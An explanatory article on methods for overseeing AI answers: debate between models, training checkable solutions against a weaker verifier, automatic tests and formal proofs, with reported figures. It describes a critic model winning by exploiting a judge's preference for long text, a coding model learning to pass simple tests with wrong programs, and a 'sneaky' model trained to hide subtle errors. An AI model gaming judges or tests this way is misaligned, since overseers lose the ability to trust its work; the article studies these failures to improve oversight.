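In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, in the hope that each side will expose the other's errors. Many experiments have used questions about long stories that the judge could not read, and the debaters relied mainly on verified quotations. Verification stops debaters from inventing quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence.

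Debate has had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early short debates did not help judges of such stories. In later work, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate on their doubtful sentences, showing raters two AI reports that quoted the web exactly and reached opposite verdicts. Raters did no better than without help, and significantly worse than raters who saw only search results and quotations.

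In new experiments, Carro and colleagues had people judge unfamiliar scientific and technical claims without a hidden text. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
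| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote among judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. But the percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, so its accuracy of 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. The debate group also started lower, and its final lead of 9 points over the group with one adviser could be due to chance. Voting produced a larger gain, while discussion among the judges after the debate produced no further gain.

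Debates can also reward length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. With limits of up to 150 words, training with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and accuracy stayed high for longer. The study used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the long critiques would have misled people.

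### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A company can train the model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of helping the rater. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. They then trained a larger model to play two roles. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. Over several rounds, the verifier learned from the sneaky solutions, so the larger model had to make subtler errors to get a high score.

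As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions became harder to judge, though the researchers warn that this pilot test had design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding errors, which could be used to plant them.

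Kim and Lee report that a model trained to write checkable solutions was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for one trained only to get answers right. Their own method avoids most of this loss of accuracy by using two models. The first learns only to solve problems, and the second rewrites those solutions for a weaker checker. The second model loses reward if it makes a wrong solution convincing, so its rewrites should ideally leave errors visible.

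Accuracy was 56.9% with the second model and 57.0% with the solver alone, but only 22.3% with the study's version of the earlier method. However, the study used small, old models and did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

### Tests and proofs

Some answers can be checked without human judgement. The answer to the pricing question, for example, can be checked with a calculator, however it is laid out. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, higher than with either AI-judged method. The checker compared only final answers, so it could not detect faulty reasoning that led to a correct one.

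Programs need tests that cover the ways they can fail. Wen and colleagues rewarded a coding model for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write wrong programs that also passed the raters' simple tests. A larger set of tests, hidden from the model, makes this harder but can still miss a case that nobody thought of.

Formal proofs can cover every case. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and confident wording or neat layout can't make it accept a faulty step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The statement is often much shorter than the proof, but if it contains a mistake, the proof could be valid and still not answer the original question.
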